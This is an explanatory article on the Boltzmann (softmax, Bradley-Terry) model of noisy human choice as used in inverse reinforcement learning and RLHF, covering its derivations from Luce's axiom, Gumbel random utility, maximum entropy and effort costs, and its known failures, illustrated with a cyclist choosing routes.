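# Boltzmann noisy rationality as the default model of human choice in preference learning

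## What does the Boltzmann model say about how people choose?

Boltzmann rationality is the assumption that people pick better options more often than worse ones, with the probability of picking an option proportional to the exponential of its value to the person. Researchers in artificial intelligence use it to infer people's preferences from what they do, such as driving a route, guiding a robot's arm, or picking the better of two chatbot answers. Psychologists and economists use the same rule. It is also called noisy rationality or the softmax choice rule, and for a choice between two options it is the Bradley-Terry model. The name Boltzmann comes from statistical physics, where a formula of the same form gives the probability of finding a system in a state of a given energy.

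*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the Boltzmann model as the most widely used model of human feedback in that field. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system against a reward function that its developers fitted to human judgements, usually comparisons.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Suppose a navigation app is meant to learn which routes a woman likes to cycle to work. She can take a river path, some back streets or a main road. The app has a record of her rides but not her reward function, which represents what she wants by assigning numbers to outcomes, actions or whole courses of behaviour. Each ride is a trajectory, a sequence of states (where she is) and actions (which way she turns), and the rewards along it add up to its return. The three routes form her choice set, the options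 from which she is assumed to choose.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Even with this assumption, the behaviour usually doesn't determine the reward function, because a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. For instance, a reward of zero for everything makes all routes equally good, so it fits any record of rides.

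The trouble gets worse once people can make mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits a person into a reward function and a "planner", the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. It points out that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Suppose the cyclist always takes the river path. She may like quiet and act on it, she may like speed but reliably pick the slowest route, or she may have no preference and ride there out of habit. All three accounts predict the same rides, so recording more of them cannot show which is right.

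Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not identify the sensible account, because the degenerate accounts are among the simplest available and an account that reverses both the reward and the planner is about as simple as the sensible one. Someone has to add an assumption about how reward leads to behaviour, because observation cannot supply it.

That assumption is the observation model, which gives the probability of each possible behaviour under a candidate reward function. When the behaviour is fixed and the candidate reward function varies, the same quantity is called the likelihood. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the observation model a "behavioural model". *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists several observation models, including one of a person who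 acts rationally apart from sparse deviations, and notes that exchanging one for another changes only the likelihood function.

### The formula

The Boltzmann model gives option c from choice set C the probability

$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r(c'))}$$

Here r(c) is the reward of the option and β, the rationality coefficient, is a non-negative number. The sum in the denominator, the partition function, makes the probabilities add to one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the same formula to demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections of a robot and the decision to switch a robot off. Many other increasing functions would also favour better options, but researchers in mathematical psychology and economics had explained why the function should be an exponential before machine learning researchers adopted the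 formula.

Dividing one option's probability by another's cancels the partition function and leaves exp(β × the difference in reward). The choice probabilities therefore depend only on differences in reward, so adding ten points to every route would not change them. Each additional point of difference multiplies the odds by e^β, which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 20 at β = 3.

If the river path has reward 2, the back streets 1 and the main road 0, then at β = 1 the exponentials of the rewards are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the probability of choosing that route.

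| Route | Reward | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 3 | β → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River path | 2 | 0.333 | 0.665 | 0.950 | 1 |
| Back streets | 1 | 0.333 | 0.245 | 0.047 | 0 |
| Main road | 0 | 0.333 | 0.090 | 0.002 | 0 |

At β = 0 the rewards have no effect, and the cyclist chooses each route with equal probability. As β grows without limit, all the probability moves to the best route, or is split evenly among the best routes if several tie. *Human irrationality* (2021) calls β the "rationality constant" because of these two extremes. At β = 1 the cyclist takes the main road on about nine rides in a hundred, and at β = 3 she takes it on about one in 420. Tripling all three rewards would have the same effect as tripling β, so a value of β means little without the units of the reward.

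### From a choice back to a reward

The app has the opposite problem. It sees the ride and wants the reward, and Bayes' rule turns the formula round:

$$P(r \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid r)\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'} P(c \mid r')\,P(r')}$$

P(r) is the prior, the probability of a candidate reward function before the ride, and P(r | c) is the posterior, its probability afterwards.

Suppose the app considers only two hypotheses and starts with even odds between them. Under the quiet hypothesis, the rewards are those in the table. Under the speed hypothesis, they are reversed, with 0 for the river path, 1 for the back streets and 2 for the main road. The cyclist takes the river path. At β = 1, that choice has a probability of 0.665 under the quiet hypothesis and 0.090 under the speed hypothesis, so the posterior for quiet is 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.090), or 0.88. Changing β alone changes how much the app learns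 from the same ride. The posterior would be 0.998 at β = 3 and would stay at 0.5 at β = 0.

A ride through the back streets would have given the app no information at any β, because both hypotheses assign that route the same probability. A choice is informative only when the candidate rewards assign it different probabilities.

The likelihood of several rides is the product of the likelihoods of the individual rides. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) justifies this by assuming that the person's way of acting does not change over time. In the cycling example, the odds in favour of quiet are then exp(2β(r − m)), where r is the number of river rides and m is the number of main-road rides. Four river rides and one main-road ride, at β = 1, give odds of about 403 to 1, which is again a posterior of 0.998.

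Realistic problems have far more than two candidate rewards, so the sum in the denominator of Bayes' rule becomes hard to compute. Ramachandran and Amir avoid computing it by using a sampling method that needs only the ratio of the posterior at two points. Jeon and colleagues recount that much of the later work computes only the single reward function that makes the observed choices most probable.

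### Why the model needs errors

A simpler model would assume that people always choose the best option. Jeon and colleagues show that when β goes to infinity, each choice becomes a constraint that the chosen option's reward must be at least as high as that of every alternative. One ride along the river would then rule out the speed hypothesis for good.

If the cyclist prefers quiet but misses her turning one morning, she may end up on the main road. In a model that doesn't allow for errors, the quiet hypothesis gives that ride a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the hypothesis's prior by zero, and no later evidence can bring it back. If the record also contains a river ride, the speed hypothesis is ruled out too. The app then has no explanations left, and Bayes' rule requires it to divide zero by zero.

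A very large finite β comes close to the same failure. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove that after a mistake the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−β × the reward the person gave up). The quiet-loving cyclist gives up two points by taking the main road, so the bound is 0.135 at β = 1 and 0.0025 at β = 3, and it shrinks exponentially as β grows. At β = 1, the app can still recover from the mistake. A main-road ride lowers the probability of the quiet hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.12, and the next river ride raises it back to 0.5.

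Ramachandran and Amir listed this tolerance as an advantage of their method, which they tested on two kinds of simulated agent in random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One agent had stopped learning slightly short of the best policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. For both agents, the method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. Neither agent's errors followed the Boltzmann formula, so the results are mild evidence that the method can work even when it assumes the wrong type of error. But both agents were near-optimal programs, and people may not be near-optimal or behave much like these programs.

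Errors also provide information about preferences. If the cyclist never made one, even a lifetime of rides would show only that she likes the river path best, not whether she prefers the back streets to the main road. At β = 1, she takes the three routes in the proportions 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The logarithm of the ratio between neighbouring proportions equals the difference in reward between those routes, which is one point in each case.

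Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, find a similar contrast in theory for an observer watching somebody who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the learner's average loss per step vanishes with time, no method is guaranteed to recover the sizes of the rewards, and the most one can hope for is to identify the best action. If the learner instead follows the Boltzmann formula on a steadily improving estimate of the rewards, a simple method that matches predicted to observed frequencies has a guarantee.

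### What the model takes for granted

The formula can extract a good deal of information from mistakes only because it assumes that worse mistakes are rarer. This is plausible when someone hesitates between two nearly equal routes, but less so when someone misses a turning, because the chance of missing it may not depend on where the wrong road leads. Suppose a cyclist picks the best route, the river path, on 90% of days and picks at random among all three routes on the rest. She then takes the river path with probability 0.933 and each of the others with probability 0.033. Fitting the Boltzmann formula to her rides would give the main road and the back streets equal value, even though their values to her differ by a full point. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a compromise from Christiano and colleagues' 2017 work, in which the labeller follows the Boltzmann rule 90% of the time and otherwise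 answers at random.

The model also assumes that a single, stable reward function r underlies every choice in the record. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that their expert is trying to maximise reward, is not exploring, and does not change policy in response to what happens. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a film recommender whose user is still finding out which genres she enjoys. Her underlying taste may be fixed, but her early choices reflect a poor estimate of it, so a recommender that treats them as settled preferences will learn the wrong thing. Changing β does not correct the poor estimate, because β only describes how reliably she acts on it.

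The model's most criticized assumption is that people's errors have no consistent direction. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a puzzle by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which cannot be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

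Under the Boltzmann formula, with any β above zero, the option people choose most often is always the one with the highest reward. A mistake that most people make is therefore indistinguishable from a preference. In their main experiments Horter and colleagues build training data in which the biased answer wins three times out of four. Fitted to such data at β = 1, the formula gives the wrong answer a reward advantage of ln 3, about 1.1 points. Another fixed β would change the size of that advantage and never its sign. (Their own remedy keeps the formula but lowers β for the particular comparisons that a language model flags as probably biased.)

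More data makes the error worse. Suppose the cyclist prefers quiet but wrongly believes that the river path is closed, and takes the main road on nine days out of ten and the river path on the other. At β = 1, the app calculates odds of nearly nine million to one against the quiet hypothesis. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues showing that repeated suboptimal actions caused inference to fail in this way. The evidence is mixed, though, because they also cite a study in which noisy rationality explained human behaviour better on various data sets.

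In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) give a testable form of the objection. They argue that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, inverting it cannot recover the correct reward when the reward is unknown. Their alternative, which allows for systematically suboptimal actions, predicted people's behaviour better in their experiments. They expected it to learn rewards better too, but left that for future work.

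## How do the choice axiom and random utility lead to the formula?

Psychologists and economists derived the Boltzmann formula in two ways. One derivation starts from a condition on choice probabilities, the choice axiom, and assumes nothing about how people think. The other, based on random utility, assumes that people always pick what seems best at the moment, but that what seems best fluctuates.

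### Luce's choice axiom

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce published his choice axiom in the book *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). Suppose a person chooses from a set A, and B is a smaller set of options inside it. Write P_A(a) for the probability that she picks option a from A, and P_A(B) for the probability that her pick lies somewhere in B. The axiom requires that, for every option a in B,

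$$P_A(a) = P_B(a)\,P_A(B)$$

The probability of picking a from the full set must equal the probability of picking something in B times the probability of picking a when only B is available. The cyclist in the earlier example satisfies this at β = 1. She takes either the river path or the back streets with probability 0.910. If the main road were closed, she would take the river path with probability 0.731. The product is 0.665, her probability of taking the river path when all three routes are open.

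The formula follows in four steps, if every option has some chance of winning against every other.

1. Write the axiom for a and again for another option b in B, and divide one equation by the other. P_A(B) cancels, which leaves P_A(a)/P_A(b) = P_B(a)/P_B(b). The odds between two options therefore do not depend on what else is available.
2. Pick any option z as a yardstick. Let v(a) be the odds of a against z when the person chooses between just those two, and set v(z) = 1.
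3. In a set that contains a, b and z, the odds of a against b are v(a)/v(b). By step 1, the odds stay the same when z is removed.
4. So P_A(b) = P_A(a) × v(b)/v(a) for every b in A. These probabilities must add to one, which gives

$$P_A(a) = \frac{v(a)}{\sum_{b \in A} v(b)}$$

A different yardstick would multiply every v by the same constant and leave the probabilities unchanged.

*A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) keeps the choice axiom but drops the assumption that every option has some chance of being chosen. The person then behaves as if she first narrowed the set to the options that are best according to some fixed preference, and then used Luce's ratios only to break ties among them. The axiom alone therefore allows a person who never makes a mistake, and bad options get a positive probability only because of the added assumption.

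### What the exponential adds

Luce's ratios contain no exponential, but we can introduce one just by changing the scale. Since v(a) is positive, for any β above zero we can define u(a) as ln v(a) / β, which gives v(a) = exp(βu(a)). If each option has its own freely adjustable utility, the exponential form can produce every set of choice probabilities that the ratios can.

The exponential rules out some patterns of choice only when utility is specified independently of the choices. Economists often build utility from features of the options. Suppose the cyclist's reward falls by 0.1 points for every minute of riding. At β = 1, the exponential then implies that she prefers a 20-minute route to an otherwise identical 30-minute route at odds of 2.7 to 1, and a 60-minute route to a 70-minute route at the same odds. If v were instead inversely proportional to riding time, the odds would be 1.5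 to 1 for the short routes and 1.17 to 1 for the long ones. Both versions satisfy Luce's axiom, so evidence for the axiom is not evidence for the exponential. We could distinguish them using records of her choices between short routes and between long ones.

If a trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards at each step, then each step multiplies the trajectory's v by exp(β × the reward of that step), because the exponential of a sum is a product. One extra point of reward therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever in the trajectory it comes.

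### Thurstone's fluctuating judgements

The other, older derivation goes back to 1927, when the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a law of comparative judgment for experiments in which people compare two things, such as the loudness of two tones. As *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) describes it in modern terms, each option has a fixed value plus random noise, and the person picks whichever has the larger total at that moment. Economists call this a random utility model.

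In the simplest version of the law, which Thurstone called Case V, the noise follows a normal distribution with the same spread for every option. If the noise is independent with standard deviation σ, the person picks a over b with probability

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u(a)-u(b)}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Thurstone had no theory of choice that required the normal distribution. He used it because it agreed well with his data, and suggested that others try different shapes.

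In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a rule for paired comparisons that needs no noise distribution. Each item has a positive rating v, and a beats b with probability v(a)/(v(a) + v(b)). This is Luce's ratio for two options, seven years before his book. With v = exp(βr), it becomes

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta\,(r(a)-r(b)))}$$

which is a logistic curve in the difference in reward. Adams and Messick showed in 1957 that a model of Thurstone's type reproduces this rule exactly when the difference between two options' noise follows a logistic distribution. That left open what the noise on each single option should look like, and whether any noise would reproduce Luce's ratios for three or more options.

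### The derivation from Gumbel noise

Random utility yields the formula when the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, also called the double exponential or type I extreme value distribution. A standard Gumbel draw G falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). Yellott credits the result to Holman and Marley, whose proof Luce and Suppes reported in 1965. Economists know it from McFadden's *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, a 1972 working paper published as a book chapter in 1974, and call the formula the multinomial logit.

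Suppose the momentary utility of option i is r(i) + sG_i, where G_i is a random draw made independently for each option and s is the scale of the noise. The person picks the option with the highest momentary utility.

1. Dividing all the utilities by s does not change which is highest, so we can compare r(i)/s + G_i instead.
2. A Gumbel draw is minus the logarithm of a waiting time Y from the standard exponential distribution. The utility of option i therefore becomes ln(v_i/Y_i), where v_i = exp(r(i)/s).
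3. This is highest for the option with the smallest Y_i/v_i, which is itself a waiting time, for an event that occurs at rate v_i.

The choice has become a race between alarm clocks, in which better options have faster clocks. Option i wins if its clock rings at some time t and no other clock has rung by then. Adding up over all possible times gives

$$P(i) = \int_0^\infty v_i e^{-v_i t} \prod_{j \neq i} e^{-v_j t}\, dt = \frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j} = \frac{\exp(r(i)/s)}{\sum_j \exp(r(j)/s)}$$

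This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1/s. The rationality coefficient is the inverse of the noise scale.

The standard deviation of the noise is about 1.28/β. At β = 1, the cyclist's feeling about each route fluctuates by about 1.28 points, more than the one-point gap between neighbouring routes. At β = 3, it fluctuates by 0.43 points.

The noise can represent information the observer lacks rather than mistakes by the person choosing. Columbia Public Health's *Discrete Choice Model and Analysis* describes the error term as standing for unobserved attributes of the options and of the people choosing. For example, a cyclist who takes the main road may have had a good reason that nobody recorded, such as a parcel to collect. The formula is the same whether the randomness comes from her errors or from the observer's ignorance, so a good fit does not show which it is. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal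 Choice Analysis*, remarked that analysts can also use, or misuse, the formula, known as the multinomial logit, without reference to any theory of choice.

### Is Gumbel noise the only noise that works?

Yellott showed that Gumbel noise is the only kind that satisfies Luce's axiom when people choose from three options as well as from pairs. With pairs alone, other noise distributions also work, because the difference between two draws from them is logistic too. But the known example is so complicated that Yellott thought nobody would be tempted to base a theory of choice on it.

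The theorem assumes that the noise is independent across options and has the same distribution for each. Without independence, choices do not determine the noise distribution. For example, adding the same random amount to every option's utility changes the distribution of each utility but not which option has the highest utility.

Yellott suspected that choices from three options would also determine every other noise distribution, but found a counterexample in a follow-up paper. The Gumbel result still holds, because its proof does not rely on this conjecture.

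Yellott also looked for a more basic reason to single out the Gumbel distribution. Suppose someone can choose one drink from a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk. If she is instead offered ten identical servings of each, and can still take only one, it seems reasonable that her probability of choosing coffee should stay the same. Yellott proved that, if every serving gets its own independent noise, only Gumbel noise guarantees this for any number of copies. The highest of ten Gumbel draws also has a Gumbel distribution, shifted upwards by the same amount for each drink, so the choice probabilities don't change. With normal noise, the highest of ten draws varies less than a single draw, so the extra copies would favour the better drink.

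The argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the noise differs between identical cups of coffee. If a person's momentary liking for coffee applied equally to all ten cups, adding copies would not change her choice probabilities under any noise distribution, so the argument would no longer be a reason to prefer Gumbel noise.

With Gumbel noise, reversing the rewards in the formula generally does not give the probability that an option has the lowest momentary utility. If the cyclist names the route with the lowest momentary utility as the worst, she names the main road with probability 0.702 at β = 1, whereas the formula with reversed rewards gives 0.665. The two differ because the Gumbel distribution is asymmetric, so reversing the sign of the noise changes its distribution. Luce had proved in 1959 that no independent noise of this type satisfies his axiom for both best and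 worst choices, unless all the options are equally good. Yellott points out that the axiom can hold for both if the fixed values are reversed but the noise is not. Whether people choose the worst option this way is an empirical question.

### How little pairs of options reveal about the noise

Thurstone's normal noise and the Gumbel noise behind Luce's formula give nearly the same probabilities for choices between two options. The table compares the logistic curve at β = 1 with a normal curve whose standard deviation, 1.702, minimizes the largest gap between the two curves.

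| Difference in reward | Logistic: better option wins | Normal: better option wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.616 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.722 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.880 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.961 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

The curves never differ by more than one percentage point. Even if we knew that two options were exactly one point apart, it would take nearly 9,000 comparisons of that pair for the gap between the predictions to reach two standard errors.

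We can test Luce's and Thurstone's models without knowing the rewards by predicting one comparison from two others. Suppose a beats b 75% of the time and b beats c 75% of the time. Luce's ratios imply that a beats c 90% of the time, and Thurstone's Case V implies 91.1%. In a third model, which Dawkins proposed in a 1969 paper on animal behaviour, a fluctuating level of excitation must cross a threshold for each option. That model implies 87.5%. Yellott reports that all three models fitted Dawkins's large set of paired comparisons very well.

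The curves differ more in relative terms when one option is much better. When the options differ by five points, the worse one is chosen about once in 150 comparisons under the logistic curve and about once in 600 under the normal curve. A single blunder is therefore stronger evidence against the true reward under the normal curve, as it is under a high β. But blunders are rare by definition, so there is little data on them.

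Ordinary paired comparisons therefore give researchers little reason to prefer one curve over the other. *Revisiting the connection between the Luce's choice rule and signal detection theory* observes that researchers seem to choose between the softmax rule and Thurstone-type models based more on the tradition of their own literature than on theory or evidence.

### The red bus and the blue bus

The best-known objection to Luce's axiom comes from the economist Gérard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book and became known as the red bus and blue bus example. A commuter chooses between a car and a blue bus and takes each half the time. The bus company then adds a red bus that differs only in colour. If she doesn't care about colour, we would expect her to drive as often as before and split her bus trips evenly between the two buses, giving probabilities of 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus.

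Luce's axiom requires the odds between the car and the blue bus to stay at 1 to 1 after the red bus arrives. The red bus is as good as the blue one, so each of the three options gets a probability of 1/3. The predicted share of trips by car therefore falls from a half to a third, even though the new bus differs from the old one only in color.

| | Car | Blue bus | Red bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the red bus | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
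| Boltzmann formula | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Intuition | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

No value of β helps, because the three options have equal rewards and the formula gives equal rewards equal probabilities at any β.

In the random utility derivation, the problem comes from assuming that the noise is independent. Independent noise gives each bus a separate chance to seem attractive on a given morning, which has the same effect as adding ln 2 / β to the reward of a single bus. In reality, most of what makes a bus attractive, such as rain or a lack of parking, affects both buses equally. If they share all their noise, the red bus gives the commuter no new reason to leave the car at home, and the probabilities match intuition.

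Econometricians replied by keeping random utility and giving up independence. In the nested logit model, which they developed in the 1970s, the analyst puts similar options into groups whose members share some of their noise. Let τ be a number between 0 and 1 that is lower when the two buses share more noise. The probability of taking either bus is then

$$P(\text{bus}) = \frac{2^{\tau}}{1+2^{\tau}}$$

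At τ = 1, this is 2/3, as in the Boltzmann formula. It is 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and approaches 1/2 as τ approaches zero. But somebody has to decide which options belong together and estimate τ. Thurstone's more general cases also allowed correlated noise, but Yellott notes that they have too many free parameters to compare directly with the axiom. McFadden advised limiting the multinomial logit to options that people see as distinct and weigh independently. A robot's possible trajectories often violate that condition because many are nearly identical.

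Blavatskyy (2023) instead weakens the choice axiom to build a model that gives the answer Debreu wanted. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014) treat Debreu's example as the best-known of several systematic violations of Luce's model that empirical studies have documented.

According to a tribute in Decision Science News, Luce meant the axiom as a simple theory with testable consequences, and he left out the similarity of options on purpose so that failures would show what to add. He did not claim that the axiom was always true. In 1977, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues recount, he wrote that perhaps its greatest strength was as a "canon of probabilistic rationality", meaning a standard for consistent choice. This is a weak defence of using the axiom to infer preferences from behaviour. The commuter who keeps driving half the time has made no mistake, and an observation model has to describe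 what people do even when it is irrational.

Similarity between options can make the Boltzmann formula predict choices wrongly even when people only compare two at a time. Suppose the cyclist is choosing between the river path and a hill road, and takes each half the time. The council then offers a version of the river path with a slightly smoother surface, which she picks over the old one 95% of the time because the two are otherwise the same. At β = 1, the formula implies a gap of 2.9 points between the two versions, and therefore that she would also pick the smoother path over the hill road 95% of the time, when more plausibly she would still take each about half the time.

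*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) describes a robust class of findings with this pattern and notes that Luce's model and its relatives do not account for how differentiated the options are. In the paper's alternative model, the choice probability depends on both this differentiation and the difference in utility. Without such a correction, a system that learns from comparisons can mistake an easy comparison for a strong preference.

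## Can the formula be derived from limited information or effort?

Researchers have also derived the Boltzmann formula from limits on information or effort. One argument starts from an observer who knows how well a person chooses on average but not how she chooses. Others start from a person who must spend effort or attention to choose well.

### Maximum entropy

Suppose an observer knows that the cyclist's three routes have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and that her average reward is 1.575. Many patterns of choice fit these facts. For example, she might take the river path with probability 0.575, the back streets with probability 0.425 and the main road never. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the observer should assume whichever of these patterns has the highest entropy, −Σ p(c) ln p(c), which measures how unpredictable the choice is. The reasoning is that assuming any other pattern would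 mean adding information the observer doesn't have.

Finding that pattern means maximizing the entropy while holding the average reward at m and the sum of the probabilities at one:

$$-\sum_c p(c)\ln p(c) + \beta\Big(\sum_c p(c)\,r(c) - m\Big) + \mu\Big(\sum_c p(c) - 1\Big)$$

Here β and μ are Lagrange multipliers, numbers that enforce the two constraints. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(c) to zero gives ln p(c) = βr(c) + μ − 1, so p(c) is proportional to exp(βr(c)). This is the Boltzmann formula, and its rationality coefficient β is the multiplier for the constraint on average reward. An average of 1.575 points corresponds to β = 1 and an entropy of 0.83. The entropy is 0.68 for the cyclist who never takes the main road. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, credit the physicist E. T. Jaynes with connecting entropy to this distribution in 1957.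 Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning applies the same argument to whole trajectories.

The exponential comes from choosing to constrain the average reward. Suppose the observer instead knew only that the cyclist takes the best route 90% of the time. The distribution with the most entropy would then give each of the other two routes a probability of 0.05, however bad they were. So the idea that worse mistakes are rarer comes from the constraint on average reward, not from maximum entropy alone.

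In preference learning, the observer doesn't know the rewards, so she can't measure the average reward. When she fixes β, she assumes an average for every candidate reward function. She also can't learn from the argument how people choose, because it leads to the same formula for anyone with the same average, whatever caused that person's mistakes.

### Is satisficing the same as Boltzmann rationality?

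In an appendix, Jeon and colleagues use maximum entropy to model satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling for a good enough option instead of searching for the best. They require the person's expected reward to equal the best available reward minus an average shortfall ε. Expected reward rises with β, so in a given choice set each ε corresponds to exactly one β. For the cyclist, a shortfall of 1 point corresponds to β = 0, a shortfall of 0.425 to β = 1 and a shortfall of 0.052 to β = 3. Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent.

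That conclusion is too strong. Simon's satisficer applies a threshold to each option, whereas ε is an average over many choices. Suppose the cyclist takes the first route that comes to mind worth at least 1 point, and this is equally likely to be the river path or the back streets. Her average shortfall is 0.5. A Boltzmann cyclist with the same average shortfall has a β of 0.83 and behaves quite differently.

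| Route | Reward | Satisficer | Boltzmann, same shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| River path | 2 | 0.5 | 0.616 |
| Back streets | 1 | 0.5 | 0.268 |
| Main road | 0 | 0 | 0.116 |

An app that fitted the Boltzmann formula to the satisficer's rides would rate the river path and the back streets equally good. It would also lower its estimate for the main road with each ride, because she never takes it.

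A fixed tolerance for loss doesn't give a fixed β either. Suppose someone always loses 0.25 points on average. When two routes are one point apart, she takes the worse one a quarter of the time, so β is 1.10. When they are ten points apart, she takes the worse one once in 40 rides, so β is 0.37. When they are only 0.3 points apart, she would lose 0.15 points on average by choosing at random, so to lose 0.25 she would have to take the worse route five times in six. Treating ε as the most she is willing to lose on average avoids this problem, but β still changes from one choice to the next.

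Jeon and colleagues' derivation supports a weaker claim. If an observer knows only a satisficer's average shortfall in a particular choice set, the Boltzmann formula is the description of her choices that assumes the least beyond that.

### Paying to depart from a default

The formula can also describe somebody who knows which option is best but finds it costly to act on that knowledge. Let q be her default distribution, which gives the probability of each choice if she makes no effort. She picks a new distribution p to maximize

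$$\sum_c p(c)\,r(c) - \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_c p(c)\ln\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

The second sum is the KL divergence of p from q, which measures how far she has moved from her default, and 1/β is the price of each unit. Define

$$p^*(c) = \frac{q(c)\exp(\beta\,r(c))}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{c'} q(c')\exp(\beta\,r(c'))$$

With this substitution, the objective becomes (ln Z − KL(p‖p*))/β. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so p = p* maximizes the objective.

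If the default is uniform, q cancels and leaves the ordinary Boltzmann formula. The KL divergence from a uniform default over N options is ln N minus the entropy of p, so the person is in effect maximizing expected reward plus 1/β times the entropy of p. The table shows this sum for two options with rewards 1 and 0, at β = 1.

| Probability of the better option | Expected reward | Entropy | Sum |
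|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 1.193 |
| 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 1.313 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.325 | 1.225 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |

The sum reaches its maximum, ln(e + 1), when the probability of picking the better option is 0.731, which is the probability the Boltzmann formula gives. Someone who always picked the better option would gain 0.269 points of reward, but the extra effort would outweigh that gain.

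Mattsson and Weibull (2002), in *Probabilistic choice and procedurally bounded rationality*, derived the formula from a model in which a person has to make an effort to bring about the outcome she wants. Matějka and McKay compare this effort to steadying a trembling hand. An earlier version, Mattsson and Weibull (2000), *Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, notes that this approach, unlike random utility, adjusts the person's achieved utility for the number of options. With a uniform default, a choice among ten identical cups of coffee is worth exactly as much to her as a single cup. In a random utility model with independent Gumbel noise, the best of the ten would seem better than a single cup by ln 10 / β on average. Both models predict the same choices, so choices alone can't show whether the extra cups made her better off.

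Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, argue for measuring effort as a KL divergence, starting from the effort needed to make an event certain. They assume that this effort depends only on the event's probability, is greater for less likely events, and adds up when someone makes the event certain in several steps. Only a multiple of −ln(probability) meets these conditions. They compare it to the physical work of squeezing a gas molecule into part of a box, which is proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which the volume shrinks.

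The third assumption produces the logarithm, but human effort may not add up in this way. If effort instead grew with the square of the change in each probability, the choice probabilities would change linearly with reward, and bad enough options would have zero probability.

### What habits do to the inference

Inferring preferences depends heavily on the default distribution. Suppose the cyclist has got used to the main road, so that without thinking she would take it with probability 0.8 and each of the other routes with probability 0.1. At β = 1, the formula with this default gives 0.408 for the river path, 0.150 for the back streets and 0.442 for the main road, so she now takes her worst route most often.

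An app that used the ordinary formula would rate the main road 0.08 points above the river path, although the main road is actually two points worse. In general, the app would infer r(c) + ln q(c) / β, which is the reward plus a bonus for habit. It could not separate the reward from the bonus, however many rides it observed in the same conditions. Raising the stakes could separate them if the habit stayed the same, because the reward would grow relative to the bonus. An option with a default probability of zero is never chosen, no matter how high its reward.

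Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite Ortega and Braun's work as a theoretical justification for the Boltzmann model, on the condition that the agent starts out indifferent between its actions. People often have prior leanings. Cundy and Filan give the example of someone who crosses a city on foot or by taxi because those methods have worked before, and who never considers borrowing a friend's bicycle. In language-model training, developers choose the default q themselves by penalizing the KL divergence from a reference model, so they know q exactly.

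### Does anyone actually solve this problem?

The effort argument assumes that a person who can't work out the best option can still find the best trade-off between reward and effort, even though that is a harder problem. Ortega and Braun reply that she searches at random until her time or energy runs out, without solving that problem, and that the formula is an observer's description of the result.

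One example is a person who draws m options at random and keeps the best. A theorem bounds the gap between her choice probabilities and those of a Boltzmann chooser whose coefficient equals m, and the bound shrinks exponentially as m grows. But when m is large, both choosers almost always pick the best option, so the theorem gives little reason to expect the same pattern of mistakes when mistakes are common.

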